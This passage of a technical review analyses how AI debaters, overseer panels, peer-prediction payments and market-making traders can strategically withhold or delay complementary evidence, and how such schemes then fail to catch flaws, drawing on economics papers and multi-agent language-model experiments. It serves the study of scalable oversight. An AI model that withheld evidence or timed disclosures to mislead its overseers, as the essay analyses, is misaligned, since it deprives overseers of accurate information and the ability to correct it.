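| 0% | 0.40 | Match | 40% |
| 20% | 0.45 | Match | 37% |
| 50% | 0.57 | Differ | 26% |
| 80% | 0.77 | Differ | 10% |
| 100% | 1.00 | Differ | 0% |

When L is below one third, Bob can hide a 0 without penalty. When L is above one third, the judge penalizes Bob's silence even if he has nothing to hide. If Alice shows a 1 and Bob has no bit, he then loses every time, although the bits match 60 percent of the time. At L = 50 percent, the judge's best ruling after Alice shows a 1 and Bob stays silent is still wrong 43 percent of the time.

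### Silence before anyone has spoken

Once Alice had shown a 1, the judge knew which bit Bob would want to show. Before she shows her bit, Bob's silence is much harder to interpret. On its own, a 1 is slightly better for him than a 0, but once Alice shows a 0, Bob wins the debate with a 0 and loses it with a 1.

Suppose Bob has to decide before Alice speaks, and the judge expects him to show a 1 and hide a 0. If there is a 50 percent chance that Bob holds a bit, his silence raises the judge's belief only from 0.48 to 0.51. If the judge is certain that he holds one, his silence raises it to 0.60. If Alice had already shown a 1, his silence would have raised the belief from 0.40 to 0.57 in the first case and to 1 in the second.

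If Bob also has a turn after Alice, the judge may learn nothing from his early silence. Whichever bit he holds, he loses nothing by waiting to see hers and then showing his own if it matches. A judge who penalised his early silence would be punishing him for staying silent when he didn't yet know whether his evidence helped him.

Silence about complementary evidence is sometimes easier to interpret. In the code review, suppose the debater arguing that the code is safe has read the network settings. If user names can't come from the internet, this debater can prove the code safe by showing the settings. Silence therefore suggests that user names can come from the internet, whatever the other debater has found. A judge who knows that the debater has read the settings can draw this conclusion before anyone mentions the missing length check, but it has little effect at that point, raising the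 estimated chance of a flaw from 9 to 30 percent. After the missing check is mentioned, silence raises the estimate from 30 to 100 percent.

Complementarity therefore makes early silence weaker evidence. It also makes silence ambiguous, but only when the missing half could turn good news into bad. The 60/40 pair has both problems. To learn from silence, a judge has to get one half disclosed first and then ask about the other.

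### Rivals who hold different evidence

Kartik, Lee and Suen (2026) show in *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* that a second agent puts no pressure on the first to disclose when evidence is independent given the answer and disclosure is free. In their model, each agent may or may not have evidence, and its reward rises or falls in proportion to the judge's belief. Each agent discloses exactly what it would if it were alone, whether the other agent is an ally or an opponent. The judge can update on each message separately, so each agent wants its own message to be as favorable to itself as possible. The judge still benefits from the second agent's evidence.

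This changes if agents lose something by disclosing evidence. An agent whose evidence is barely worth disclosing knows that the judge will read its silence too harshly. If another agent is also reporting, that agent's evidence will on average correct some of the judge's mistake, so staying quiet becomes more attractive. In one of Kartik and colleagues' examples, the judge's expected squared error rises from 0.186 with one agent to 0.190 with two agents who have opposite aims. If agents instead lose something by hiding evidence, perhaps because it may come to light later and bring a penalty, each agent discloses more when the other does.

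*Investment in concealable information by biased experts*, an earlier paper by Kartik, Lee and Suen (2017), found a related problem with gathering evidence. Adding an expert can make each of the others invest less in finding out the truth, so a judge may do better with fewer, better-informed experts.

Other models assume that all informed experts know the same thing. Under that assumption, the 2026 paper finds that two agents with opposite aims each disclose less than they would alone, even when disclosure is free. If Alice wants the judge's belief to be high and says nothing, the judge would normally suspect that she is hiding low evidence. But if Bob, who wants the belief to be low, is also silent, he might be hiding high evidence. Each agent's silence therefore makes the judge somewhat less suspicious of the other's.

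*Strategic information revelation when experts compete to influence* (Bhattacharya and Mukherjee, 2013) uses a model of this kind to give an example in which a judge does better with like-minded experts than with opposed ones. *On the Optimality of Diverse Expert Panels in Persuasion Games* (Bhattacharya, Goltsman and Mukherjee, 2017) shows that when this happens depends on whether the experts tend to be informed at the same time.

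For example, suppose a judge has to estimate the share of inputs on which a program fails, and every share from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Each of two experts has a 50 percent chance of knowing the true share. If one wants a high estimate and the other a low one, the judge who hears nothing guesses 0.50. If both want a low estimate, silence from both is more suspicious, and the judge guesses 0.67. Both experts will then reveal any share below 0.67, so the judge has two chances of learning it. In their model, the expected squared errors work out as follows:

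| When the experts are informed | Opposed experts | Both want a low estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Independently of each other | 0.042 | 0.037 |
| Always together | 0.042 | 0.057 |

The like-minded panel is better in the first row because one expert can fill in when the other knows nothing. In the second row, the two like-minded experts always know the same things, so the second expert adds nothing. Bhattacharya and colleagues prove that opposed experts are best only when the correlation between what the experts know is high enough. In AI debate, two copies of one model with the same files are therefore better suited to arguing opposite sides than two agents with separate sources, at least when each source could reveal the whole answer.

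The 60/40 pair fits neither group of models. Neither bit reveals the answer by itself, so Alice and Bob don't hold the same information, and the bits aren't independent given the answer. Kartik and colleagues say that a general analysis of evidence that remains correlated given the answer appears intractable. Their finding that a rival changes nothing fails here, since when Bob holds a 1, he shows it after Alice shows a 1 and hides it after she shows a 0. In their model, when agents report in turn, the first report can change how strong the second agent's evidence must be before that agent discloses it, but it never turns favourable evidence into unfavourable evidence.

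### Proof of when the evidence was obtained

So far the answer has stayed the same throughout the exchange. If it can change, an agent has another reason to delay, because the judge may mistake old evidence for new. *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (Kolb and Zhou, 2026) studies an agent that receives one piece of evidence at a random time and chooses when to disclose it. The agent always wants the judge to believe that the current state is good. For example, the agent might maintain a program that sometimes breaks, and its evidence might be a single test result.

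If the result carries a verifiable date, the agent discloses a pass immediately, because waiting can't make the pass look more recent and the judge thinks less of the program in the meantime. The agent withholds a failure until it is old enough to be only weak evidence of the program's present condition. By then, disclosing the failure would leave the judge's opinion of the program no lower than continued silence would.

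Suppose the program switches between working and broken once a week on average, starts with an even chance of working, and takes two weeks on average to produce a test result. Kolb and Zhou's equations then imply that the agent discloses a failure about eight days after it occurs, when the judge would put the chance that the program works at 45 percent whether or not the agent disclosed it. If a broken program could not recover, the agent would never disclose a failure.

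If test results are undated, the agent may also hold back a pass. It loses little from a short delay if the judge already thinks the program is probably working, and a pass disclosed later looks more recent than it is. Suppose a working program breaks at a rate of 0.5 per week and never recovers, and the agent discounts future rewards at the same rate. If the judge starts out 95 percent confident that the program works and would assume any pass had just been obtained, the agent gains about ten times as much from a brief delay as it loses.

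The judge will come to expect this, so the agent can't fool the judge indefinitely. In the equilibrium that Kolb and Zhou construct for this case, the agent at first discloses nothing, then releases old passes at random times, and eventually discloses each new pass immediately. If the starting confidence is between 50 and 75 percent, the agent skips the first phase. If it is 50 percent or below, the agent discloses every pass immediately from the start.

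The bits in the 60/40 pair never change, so Bob can't gain by making his look recent. A timestamp could still show that he had his bit before Alice spoke and chose to wait, so a judge could penalise the delay. But the judge sees the timestamp only if Bob shows the bit. If he never does, it doesn't help the judge tell whether he is hiding a 0 or has nothing to show.

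## Panels of critics and overseers

Bob hides his 0 because he wants the judge to rule that the bits match. An overseer on a panel has no assigned side, so it lacks that motive. But half of a complementary pair can still go unreported because of the panel's rules. Every panel needs a rule for when to stop, and most need one for setting rewards.

### Stopping when the overseers agree

A simple way to run a panel is to let the overseers exchange estimates until they agree. Robert Aumann showed in 1976 that honest people with the same prior beliefs who keep announcing their estimates will end up agreeing. Scott Aaronson showed in 2005 that they can agree quickly, because the number of bits they must exchange depends on how closely they want to agree, not on how much each of them knows.

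Neither result guarantees that they agree on the right answer. In Kong and Schoenebeck's example of false consensus, two overseers each see one fair coin. Both put the chance that the coins differ at 50 percent and stop there, although together they have enough information to know. Both report honestly, and neither could have given a better estimate. They miss the answer because they share their estimates but not the evidence behind them.

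With the 60/40 pair, the outcome depends on whether the overseers react to each other's numbers. If they take turns, the first one's estimate reveals its bit, and the second answers with certainty. But suppose the judge polls both at once and stops if they agree:

| The two bits | Probability | Estimates that the bits differ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two 1s | 0.36 | 40% and 40% | Stops at 40% |
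| Two 0s | 0.16 | 60% and 60% | Stops at 60%, though the bits match |
| One 1 and one 0 | 0.48 | 40% and 60% | Continues |

This panel stops exactly when the bits match, and 16 percent of the time it stops with both overseers favouring the wrong answer. One more round would fix this, because each overseer would infer from the other's 60 percent that the other's bit is 0.

An overseer can recognise complementary evidence only if it knows what the other overseer was looking at. In the code review, suppose one reviewer has found the missing length check and a colleague says "30 percent". If the reviewer knows that the colleague was looking at where user names come from, the reviewer can conclude that they come from outside, since the colleague would otherwise have said zero. A reviewer who thinks the colleague was also judging the length check will take the number as agreement and miss this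 information.

### When agreement means that the evidence is pooled

In *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals*, Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner (2021) looked for conditions that rule out false consensus. They define disagreement, ε, as a quarter of the average squared difference between the two overseers' estimates, and inaccuracy as the average squared difference between an overseer's estimate and the one it would give if it knew all the evidence. If the evidence meets their version of the substitutes condition, inaccuracy is at most 10 × ε^(1/3), however the conversation went.

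The proof has three steps:

1. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into short intervals. If Alice's and Bob's estimates are usually close, they usually fall in the same interval, so Bob would learn little from hearing which interval Alice's estimate is in.
2. Consider an outsider who knows only that interval. The rest of Alice's evidence can't move the outsider far, because her estimate lies within the interval.
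3. Since the evidence consists of substitutes, it moves Bob, who already has evidence of his own, even less. Bob is therefore already close to the estimate he would reach with all the evidence.

The third step fails for the two fair coins, because seeing Alice's coin doesn't change the outsider's probability estimate but changes Bob's by 50 percentage points.

The guarantee is weak in practice. To ensure an average squared error of 0.01 (a typical error of ten percentage points), the two estimates would typically have to differ by no more than about 0.006 percentage points. This is a worst-case bound, so many panels will be much more accurate than it guarantees.

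The condition is also demanding, because the signals must be substitutes at the start and remain so after any messages that narrow down what each overseer could hold. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), a later presentation of the result, therefore limits it to "a particular notion" of substitutes. Chen and Waggoner's example with a shared question and a split question shows why the weaker definition isn't enough. Those signals are substitutes overall, but once both agents have announced the answer to the shared question, only the two complementary bits are left, and the agents agree on 50 percent.

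Frongillo and colleagues also show that if evidence misses their condition by at most δ, the bound on inaccuracy rises by δ. For the two fair coins, ε is 0 and δ is 0.25. The actual squared error is also 0.25, since an estimate of one half is always 0.5 from the truth.

Kong and Schoenebeck prove a limit on how much evidence a panel can leave unshared when its members' signals are independent given the answer. They also limit how long the panel takes to agree. Suppose the overseers take turns announcing their honest estimates. If some overseer could still add more than ε bits, the next round adds at least ε/2 bits, on average, to what everyone knows. A yes-or-no question contains at most one bit, so this can happen in at most 2/ε rounds, or 200 rounds if ε is 0.01. The limit on rounds holds for any evidence, while the limit on unshared evidence requires substitutes. A panel with complementary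 evidence therefore reaches this kind of agreement just as reliably, but may have pooled very little.

Agreement here means that no overseer's own evidence would move the public estimate much. Matching votes are a weaker sign than agreement in this sense. Suppose a panel votes in turn on how a fair coin landed, and each member has an independent report that is right 80 percent of the time. If the first two vote heads, a third member whose report says tails still puts heads at 80 percent, so the third and all later members vote heads whatever their reports say. The first two are both wrong 4 percent of the time, and the rest of the panel then repeats their mistake. Economists call this herding, and Kong and Schoenebeck describe it as essentially a false consensus about which action to take. It can happen even with substitutes, because a vote conveys little of what the voter knows.

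How agreement is measured also matters. Frongillo and colleagues give the example of two experts who put the chance of a catastrophe at 10⁻¹⁰ and 10⁻². The squared difference is tiny, although one estimate is a hundred million times the other. They therefore extend their theorem to measures based on the log score, which give such a gap more weight.

With substitutes, overseers who agree closely will stay fairly close for the rest of the conversation. With complements, the estimate can go unchanged for many turns without this being evidence that the question is settled. Suppose ten overseers each see the result of one fair coin flip, and the question is whether the number of heads is odd. If they report their results one at a time, the estimate stays at 50 percent for nine turns and moves to 0 or 100 percent on the tenth. A judge who stops once three reports in a row leave the estimate unchanged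 will stop after the third report, with the estimate still at 50 percent.

### Paying overseers by comparing their reports

Sharing the evidence itself would prevent false consensus, but an overseer may need an incentive to make the effort. Peer prediction can provide one even when nobody will learn the true answer. *An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong, 2016) proposes a general version that rewards each agent according to a measure of the mutual information between its report and a peer's.

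This payment discourages an overseer from adding noise to its report or leaving something out, because neither can make the report more informative about what its peer will say. This follows from the data processing inequality, under which altering a signal without new evidence never increases its mutual information with anything else.

Robertson and Koyejo (2025) turned the idea into a test for language models in *Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step*. Their scheme shows a model two responses and asks whether they describe the same source. Some pairs do, and the rest are shuffled. The score is the share of real pairs the model identifies correctly, plus the same share for shuffled pairs, minus one. Both the responding agents and the overseer receive rewards based on this score.

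For example, two reports that are each correct 80 percent of the time agree 68 percent of the time if they describe the same toss of a fair coin, and 50 percent of the time if they describe different tosses. A model that answers "same" whenever the reports agree therefore scores 0.68 + 0.50 − 1 = 0.18.

Robertson and Koyejo tested information-based scores in ten domains. The probability that a score ranked a pair of faithful responses above a pair that included a problematic one was between 0.64 and 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. When the researchers altered responses to fool the evaluator, this probability stayed above 0.70 for the same-source score but fell to between 0.54 and 0.67 for models asked to judge quality directly.

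Peer prediction can also provide a training reward. Qiu and colleagues used it to train an 8-billion-parameter model that earlier malicious training had made less truthful. The model regained most of its lost truthfulness, even when a model about one sixtieth its size computed the reward. In separate tests, models acting as judges did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the size gap was more than a hundredfold.

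### Why independent halves earn nothing

Like the two facts in the code review, the bits in the 60/40 pair are independent, so peer prediction pays nothing for them. The mutual information between two bits A and B is:

I(A; B) = sum over a and b of P(a, b) × log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)) ]

Because the bits are independent, P(a, b) equals P(a) × P(b) for every combination. When both bits are 1, for instance, each side is 0.36. The ratio is therefore always 1, its logarithm is 0, and the payment is zero. By the data processing inequality, no other way of reporting can earn more. If opening the file takes any effort, the overseer does best not to open it.

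A better formula for comparing the two reports wouldn't help. Suppose Alice never opens her file and invents a bit, choosing 1 with probability 0.6. Her invented bit and Bob's real one then have the same joint distribution as two honest bits. Any payment calculated only from the two reports therefore has the same expected value whether Alice invents her bit or reports it honestly. *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) requires independent reports to earn zero on average so that an agent can't profit by answering at random, but this also means honest independent evidence earns nothing.

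The two bits reveal something about each other only once the answer is known, and peer prediction has to pay without it.

Rewarding simple matches is even worse. If Bob reports honestly, Alice's report matches his 52 percent of the time when she is also honest and 60 percent of the time when she always says 1, so she gains by concealing her 0s.

Other schemes rule out evidence like this by assumption. Theorists often require signals to be "stochastically relevant", which *Partial Truthfulness in Minimal Peer Prediction Mechanisms with Limited Knowledge* (2017) defines as different signals leading an agent to different beliefs about its peer's signal. Alice thinks Bob has a 60 percent chance of holding a 1 whichever bit she holds, so their bits fail this requirement. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, pay reviewers for each pair of items they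 rank in the same order as a peer. They assume that reviewers' impressions are independent given the items' true qualities, and that each reviewer is more likely to see two items in the right order than in the wrong one. An honest comparison is then more likely to match the peer's than to contradict it. But an overseer holding a 0 from the 60/40 pair expects an honest report to contradict its peer's, since the peer probably holds a 1.

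Most real reports combine shared material with material that only one overseer has. Suppose both code reviewers read a description of the change, and each also reads a separate file whose contents are independent of everything the other has read. A mutual-information payment rewards them for repeating the description and pays nothing for what they found in their own files. Under a word limit, this repetition can crowd out the finding that the judge needs. Robertson and Koyejo acknowledge the related weakness that agents could raise their scores by adding shared but unhelpful content.

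A third overseer could give the scheme a basis for payment. Suppose Carol can't see either bit but has a report on whether they differ that is right 80 percent of the time. On its own, Alice's bit reduces the uncertainty about Carol's report by only 0.010 bits, but once Bob's bit is known, Alice's reduces it by 0.268 bits. The scheme could therefore use Carol's report as a noisy substitute for the truth and reward both halves of the evidence with a payment based on how well Alice's and Bob's reports jointly predict hers, provided that Carol reports honestly.

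### Complementary evidence that is correlated

Independence is the obstacle here, because complementary evidence doesn't have to be independent. In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) propose a scheme that can handle some complementary evidence. The designer doesn't know the AI agents' preferences, abilities or knowledge. Together these make up an agent's type, which it reports before acting.

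The scheme treats each agent's report as a forecast of the other agents' reports and scores it with the quadratic rule. It multiplies the score by a number large enough that an agent would lose more by lying than it could gain. It also cancels the agent's interest in the prescribed action and imposes an unlimited penalty for any other action. If no two types of an agent have the same beliefs about the other agents, the designer can get the agents to carry out any plan they are capable of.

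In the paper's worked example, each of two agents is either H or L. Half of the time both are H, and the rest of the time exactly one is L. The human wants both agents to act only if both are H, while each agent always prefers to act. Their evidence is complementary. Under the log score, learning one agent's type adds 0.311 bits about whether both are H, and learning the other's then adds 0.689. But the types are also correlated. An L knows that the other agent is H, while an H thinks there is a one in three chance that the other is L. The expected scores, before multiplying, are:

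| Agent's true type | Reports H | Reports L |
|---|---|---|
| H | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| L | 7/9 | 1 |

Both types do better by telling the truth, and by the same margin of 2/9.

The 60/40 pair doesn't meet the scheme's condition if the agents share prior beliefs and differ only in their bits. Whichever bit Alice reports, the scheme converts it to the same forecast, a 60 percent chance that Bob reports a 1. Her expected score is 0.52 either way, and the two expected scores would still be equal if both were multiplied by a million.

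A slight correlation would be enough in principle, though the rewards might have to be very large. Suppose Bob holds a 1 with probability 0.61 when Alice holds a 1, and 0.585 when she holds a 0. Lying then lowers Alice's expected score by only 0.00125, so the designer may have to multiply the score by 800 times the most she could gain from lying. Bergemann and colleagues point out that large rewards needn't cost money when the agents are AI systems. But their scheme also requires the designer to know what each type believes about the others, and when the correlation is this small, a minor mistake about those beliefs could reverse the incentive.

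### Market making

Another way to do without the truth is to reward agents for changing a prediction of what a person will conclude. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, proposed this in *AI safety via market making*. For a yes-or-no question, the procedure works as follows:

1. A model called the market maker predicts the probability that a human will give to "yes" at the end of the procedure.
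2. A second model, the trader, writes a piece of text intended to change that prediction as much as possible.
3. The market maker reads the text and makes a new prediction. The two models repeat these steps until the predictions stop changing.
4. The human reads everything the trader wrote and gives a final probability.
5. Training rewards the market maker at each step for being close to the human's final probability, and the trader at each step for how far its text moved the prediction.
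6. After training, the developers discard the trader and use the market maker to answer questions.

If the predictions have stopped changing, ideally no further argument would change the human's mind. A fully trained market maker should therefore predict straight away what the human would think after seeing every relevant argument.

The proposal requires both models to be myopic, so that each optimizes only its reward for the current step. Hubinger warns that a trader that plans ahead might release information in small pieces. The 60/40 pair shows how this could earn it more reward. Suppose the trader has both bits, 1 and 0, and the market maker takes each disclosure at face value. Revealing both together moves the prediction from 0.48 to 1, a change of 0.52. Revealing the 1 first lowers the prediction to 0.40, and revealing the 0 then raises it to 1, for a total change of 0.68. A myopic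 trader would reveal both bits immediately, if they fit in one message.

Hubinger sees the need for myopia as an advantage over debate, because checking whether a model plans ahead at all should be easier than checking how far ahead it plans. In debate, an agent may plan within a debate but must not plan across debates. Hubinger suggests using the market maker, with tools for inspecting a model's internals, to help check the trader.

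Myopia can cause a different problem when the evidence doesn't fit in one message. Suppose the trader knows how two fair coins landed but can reveal only one per message. Revealing the first coin doesn't move the prediction, so a myopic trader earns nothing for it and has no reason to reveal it, even though doing so would make the second coin informative. The trader may instead look for another argument that moves the prediction even slightly. If it finds none, the predictions stop changing and the procedure ends in a false consensus. A market maker that already knew how the coins landed could avoid this by predicting the final answer from the start, but only if it expected the human to eventually learn both results.

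The result that agents with complementary evidence wait for each other doesn't apply to the original proposal, which has only one trader and rewards it one step at a time, but it could apply to a version with several traders. Suppose Alice and Bob are both traders and each holds one bit of the 60/40 pair. On average, the first to speak moves the prediction by 0.096 and the second by 0.48. As with a market scoring rule, whether they wait would depend on whether training credits each trader with its total over the exchange or with each message separately.

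### A trader that withholds to stay unpredictable

A commenter on *AI safety via market making* described another reason to withhold information, one that doesn't depend on complementarity. In the example, many coins have been flipped, and the human has to estimate how many landed heads. The human can check one coin at a time and counts each unseen coin as half a head. Both models can see all the coins. Each coin the trader reveals changes the human's estimate by half a head, whatever the other coins show.

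If the trader always revealed every coin, the market maker would learn to predict the true total from the start. The prediction would then never move, and the trader would earn nothing. A trader that sometimes reveals a coin and sometimes says nothing stays unpredictable, so it keeps earning a reward at each step.

Hubinger replied that such a trader isn't myopic in the required sense, because a properly myopic trader would take the market maker's current prediction as given, without considering how its own habits had shaped it. The commenter asked how anyone would train a model to do this, and guessed that the training procedure would not converge on the truth even with unlimited data. Hubinger answered that suitable training at least wouldn't push the trader away from this kind of myopia, but that producing it would take an additional constraint. He said nobody yet knew whether the constraint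 suggested in the proposal would work.

### Market making with language models

In Gho and colleagues' version, the market maker and the trader were copies of the same language model. The exchange ended after the market maker gave ten judgments, or earlier if its last three probabilities were within 0.2 of one another. The researchers then compared the accuracy of the final judgment with that of the first.

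The experiments covered 16 models and five sets of questions about facts, common sense and ethics. Average accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points in the Qwen family, depending on the question set. The average change ranged from −1.0 to +2.7 points for the GPT models and from −0.9 to +5.0 for the Llama models. Individual results varied much more. Qwen 14B gained 20 points on questions about justice, while the two open-weight GPT models each lost accuracy on four of the five sets.

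These results suggest that arguing with a copy of itself can help a model correct its first answer. They don't show whether a trader would withhold evidence, because neither copy had private evidence and the researchers assumed that both acted in good faith. The models also followed prompts without being rewarded for moving the prediction, so the trader could not learn that withholding evidence might increase its reward.

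The stopping rule could be a problem if the evidence were complementary. In the 60/40 pair, the prediction starts at 0.48 and rises to 0.60 when the trader reveals a 0. If the trader's next message adds nothing relevant, the last three predictions are 0.48, 0.60 and 0.60. These are within 0.2 of one another, so the exchange ends before the second bit is revealed.

### When each needs the other's next idea

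In the cases discussed so far, both halves of the evidence existed from the start. Complementarity can instead encourage agents to disclose when one agent's disclosure helps the other discover something new, as an economic model of conversations between competitors shows.

Two firms take turns. The first has an idea for cutting costs and can share it or keep quiet. If it shares the idea, the second firm has probability *p* of finding an improvement, which it can share in turn. If the first firm keeps quiet or shares a useless idea, the second can't find the improvement. The conversation ends when one of them fails to come up with anything or decides to stop.

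Sharing has a cost because a firm earns nothing from the customers both firms compete for if its rival's costs are equally low. Suppose the firms compete for 10 percent of their customers, each firm has a 50 percent chance of improving on the last idea, and the first idea cuts costs by 5 percent. Each later idea saves 95 percent as much as the one before. If the first firm keeps its idea to itself, it earns 0.05 per customer. If both firms share everything, their costs fall by 9.5 percent on average, and the first firm earns 0.086 per customer even though it makes no profit from the customers it competes for.

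In this version of the model, honest sharing is an equilibrium whenever *p* × *b* is at least as large as the share of customers for whom the firms compete, where *b* is the value of each new idea relative to the last. Here the condition holds when that share is at most 47.5 percent. If the firms' ideas were not complementary, so that each firm could find its next idea without the other's help, sharing would only strengthen a competitor, and no equilibrium would involve honest sharing.

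In the forecasting market, Bob reports his bit whether or not Alice reports hers, so she can wait and use it. But in the conversation between firms, if one firm says nothing, the other never comes up with its next idea. The firms also benefit directly from what they learn, whereas an agent in a forecasting market benefits only from improvements it makes itself.

A panel of code reviewers could resemble either case. If two reviewers have each already read a separate file, both may wait. But if the second reviewer will check where user names come from only after hearing about the missing length check, the first has little to gain by waiting, because the second would not look. Speaking becomes attractive if the second reviewer's discovery is likely to lead the first to another one, such as that the program runs with full control of the machine.

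Even a modest chance that the colleague will look anyway can restore the incentive to wait. Suppose Alice and Bob receive payments for improving a shared forecast, Alice speaks first and last, and Bob has a 10 percent chance of finding his bit of the 60/40 pair without a prompt from her. Alice earns 0.028 bits if she speaks on her first turn. If she waits, she earns 0.971 bits when Bob finds his bit and 0.028 when he doesn't, an average of 0.12.

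In the economic model, one of the firms can also go on to talk to a third. To get a single new idea back, it would first have to share everything the first conversation produced. With the numbers above, it does so only if that conversation produced six ideas or fewer, so the most valuable findings tend to stay in small groups. Competing overseers could behave the same way. A pair who had worked out most of a serious flaw would then have less reason to tell a third overseer than a pair who had barely started.

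## What experiments show about people and language models

Kong and Schoenebeck, and Chen and Waggoner, predict that agents under a market scoring rule will disclose substitutes early and complements late. The direct test keeps the agents and the payment rule the same, switches the evidence from substitutes to complements, and records the turn on which each fact appears. Testing only one type of evidence would prove little, since agents also leave facts out for non-strategic reasons.

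### Prediction markets with people

Jian and Sami (2012), in *Aggregation and Manipulation in Prediction Markets*, ran essentially this test in a laboratory. They varied how information was spread among the traders, and whether people traded in a fixed sequence or whenever they liked. In the fixed-sequence markets, traders delayed more when their information was complementary, and the market took longer to combine what they knew. The traders did not bluff more, although the theory of the time predicted they would. This fits better with Gao and colleagues' later finding that the first trader passes.

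The predictions failed when people could trade at any time, possibly because traders could not count on another turn without a fixed sequence. Most debate and critique protocols fix the order of turns, so they resemble the markets in which people did delay. However, abandoning the fixed order is not an obvious remedy, because the fixed-sequence markets were also more accurate.

The wording of the bet can also matter. In *Security Design and Information Aggregation in Markets*, Chen and Kwasnica compared two securities in laboratory markets and found that traders combined their information significantly better with one than with the other. This result is about how much information reaches the price, not how soon.

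### Groups of people with private facts

Psychologists have mostly studied groups whose members have no reason to hide anything. In a hidden profile task, the facts that everyone knows favour the wrong option, and the group can see which option is right only by combining facts that each member alone knows. For a group that has to choose, these private facts are usually complements, because any one of them by itself still leaves the wrong option looking better.

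Stasser and Titus introduced the design in 1985 with four-person groups choosing among candidates for student president. The best candidate was chosen by 83 percent of groups when every member had all the facts, but by fewer than a quarter when the same facts were split among the members. A 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups with a hidden profile were eight times less likely to find the right answer than groups with full information. Groups also talked far more about what everyone already knew than about what only one member knew.

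Part of groups' tendency to mention shared facts more often than unshared ones can arise without any motive to withhold. Suppose each of four members independently has a 30 percent chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact known to all four then comes up 76 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for a fact known to only one. These experiments therefore test whether groups can pool what they know, and provide little evidence about strategic withholding.

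Two later studies gave people a reason to withhold information. In *Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information*, Toma and Butera (2009) had three-person groups solve a hidden profile while either cooperating or competing. Competing members withheld more of their private facts, but the amount of shared information they mentioned did not differ significantly. They also made worse decisions, mainly because they were reluctant to give up their first choice. The withheld facts did not account for the difference. In a second experiment, mistrust helped predict who withheld. Steinel, Utz and Koning (2010) found that people with cooperative motives honestly revealed information that was private and important, while selfish people hid it or lied about it.

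These two studies do concern strategic withholding, since motives differ while the evidence stays the same. But they don't compare complements with substitutes. A competitive person might hide a private fact of either kind, so the studies don't show how much complementarity adds to withholding. Jian and Sami's markets are better evidence of this.

### Language models with private facts

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) presents HiddenBench, a set of 65 hidden-profile tasks for groups of language models. In one task, four agents choose where to evacuate a town. One knows that the water is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. These facts rule out West City only when combined. The other two agents hold a similar pair of facts about the tunnel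 to East Town. Nobody tells the agents that their information differs.

On three such tasks, people and GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern:

| | Before discussion | After discussion | Given all the facts, no discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12.5% | 38.5% | 60.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.8% | 23.3% | 73.3% |

Across 15 models and all 65 tasks, groups scored an average of 30.1 percent after discussion, compared with 80.7 percent for a single agent with all the facts. The best group, all copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 67.1 percent. The automatic pipeline that wrote most of the tasks kept only those that GPT-4.1 agents usually failed alone and usually solved with full information, so the benchmark measures performance on hard cases, not how often they arise.

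To find out where the groups went wrong, Li and colleagues made every agent state all the information it had in the first round. On 18 tasks, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 3.7 to 92.6 percent and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 17.3 to 98.2 percent. The models could use the facts once they had them, but they had failed to share their own or ask for the others'.

No agent gained anything by staying quiet, so their failure to pool evidence was not strategic withholding. Instructions helped only partly. On the three original tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information differed raised accuracy from 23.3 to 36.7 percent, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7 percent. Longer discussions didn't solve the problem either, since accuracy was lower after 20 rounds than after 15.

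The researchers also varied how friendly the agents were, which is the closest they came to varying incentives. Accuracy was 20.0 percent with a cooperative prompt, 1.7 percent with a conflictual one and 25.8 percent with a very conflictual one, and no group reached a correct majority under either conflictual prompt. This erratic pattern is hard to interpret as strategic. Prompting agents to argue doesn't reward them for winning, and accuracy alone isn't enough to tell whether an agent hid a fact or mentioned it and failed to persuade anyone. Adding one dissenter to a group of four gave similarly mixed results, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy to 49.2 percent and cutting Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 percent.

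A simple change to the discussion worked much better, raising GPT-4.1's accuracy on the 18 tasks from 3.7 to 80.0 percent. For two rounds, each agent shared one or two relevant facts and gave a reason why the leading option might be wrong. The agents then summarised the evidence and voted.

In *Consilience*, Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) used a controller to choose which agent speaks next and what it should do, based on the discussion so far and the agents' stated probabilities. The controller can have an agent challenge the leading answer, explain a disagreement or supply a new fact, and it directs requests for evidence to whoever has spoken least. Across 12 models on HiddenBench, average accuracy was 26 percent when agents took turns and 83 percent with a controller that followed fixed rules. For 11 of the 12 models, the best version of the method for that model did at least as well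 as a single round of votes by fully informed agents. Removing the step that asks a quiet agent for its facts reduced accuracy the most. The method needs much more computation than taking turns, because it tries out several possible next messages and keeps one.

Both results depend on agents that answer honestly when asked. An agent that gained by withholding one of two complementary pieces of evidence could answer the same request with a harmless fact. The gains therefore show that better questions can fix forgetfulness or poor judgement about relevance. Whether better questions also work on agents with a motive to hide evidence is untested.

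Agents can also keep a conclusion to themselves. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) compares what agents say publicly with the answers they give privately after each round. On one set of 120 tasks, it varies how many members of a five-agent team start with the right answer, from none to three. It reports that discussion helps less when members don't voice their disagreement. Comparing public and private answers could distinguish an agent that missed the importance of its evidence from one that understood it and said nothing, although the models in this study were not rewarded for staying silent.

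### Language models that trade and bargain

Among experiments with language models, *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026) comes closest to testing the predictions about timing. In 4,076 prediction markets with a logarithmic scoring rule, three models traded in a fixed order for three, six or nine rounds. The evidence was three independent yes-or-no signals, each equally likely to be yes or no. In most set-ups each trader saw one signal, but in the hardest each saw only the other two traders' signals.

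A short calculation shows how complementary this evidence was. The middle columns give the average number of bits that each trader's evidence adds, if all of them report honestly in turn:

| Question, and how many signals each trader sees | First trader | Second | Third | Typical final probability of the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
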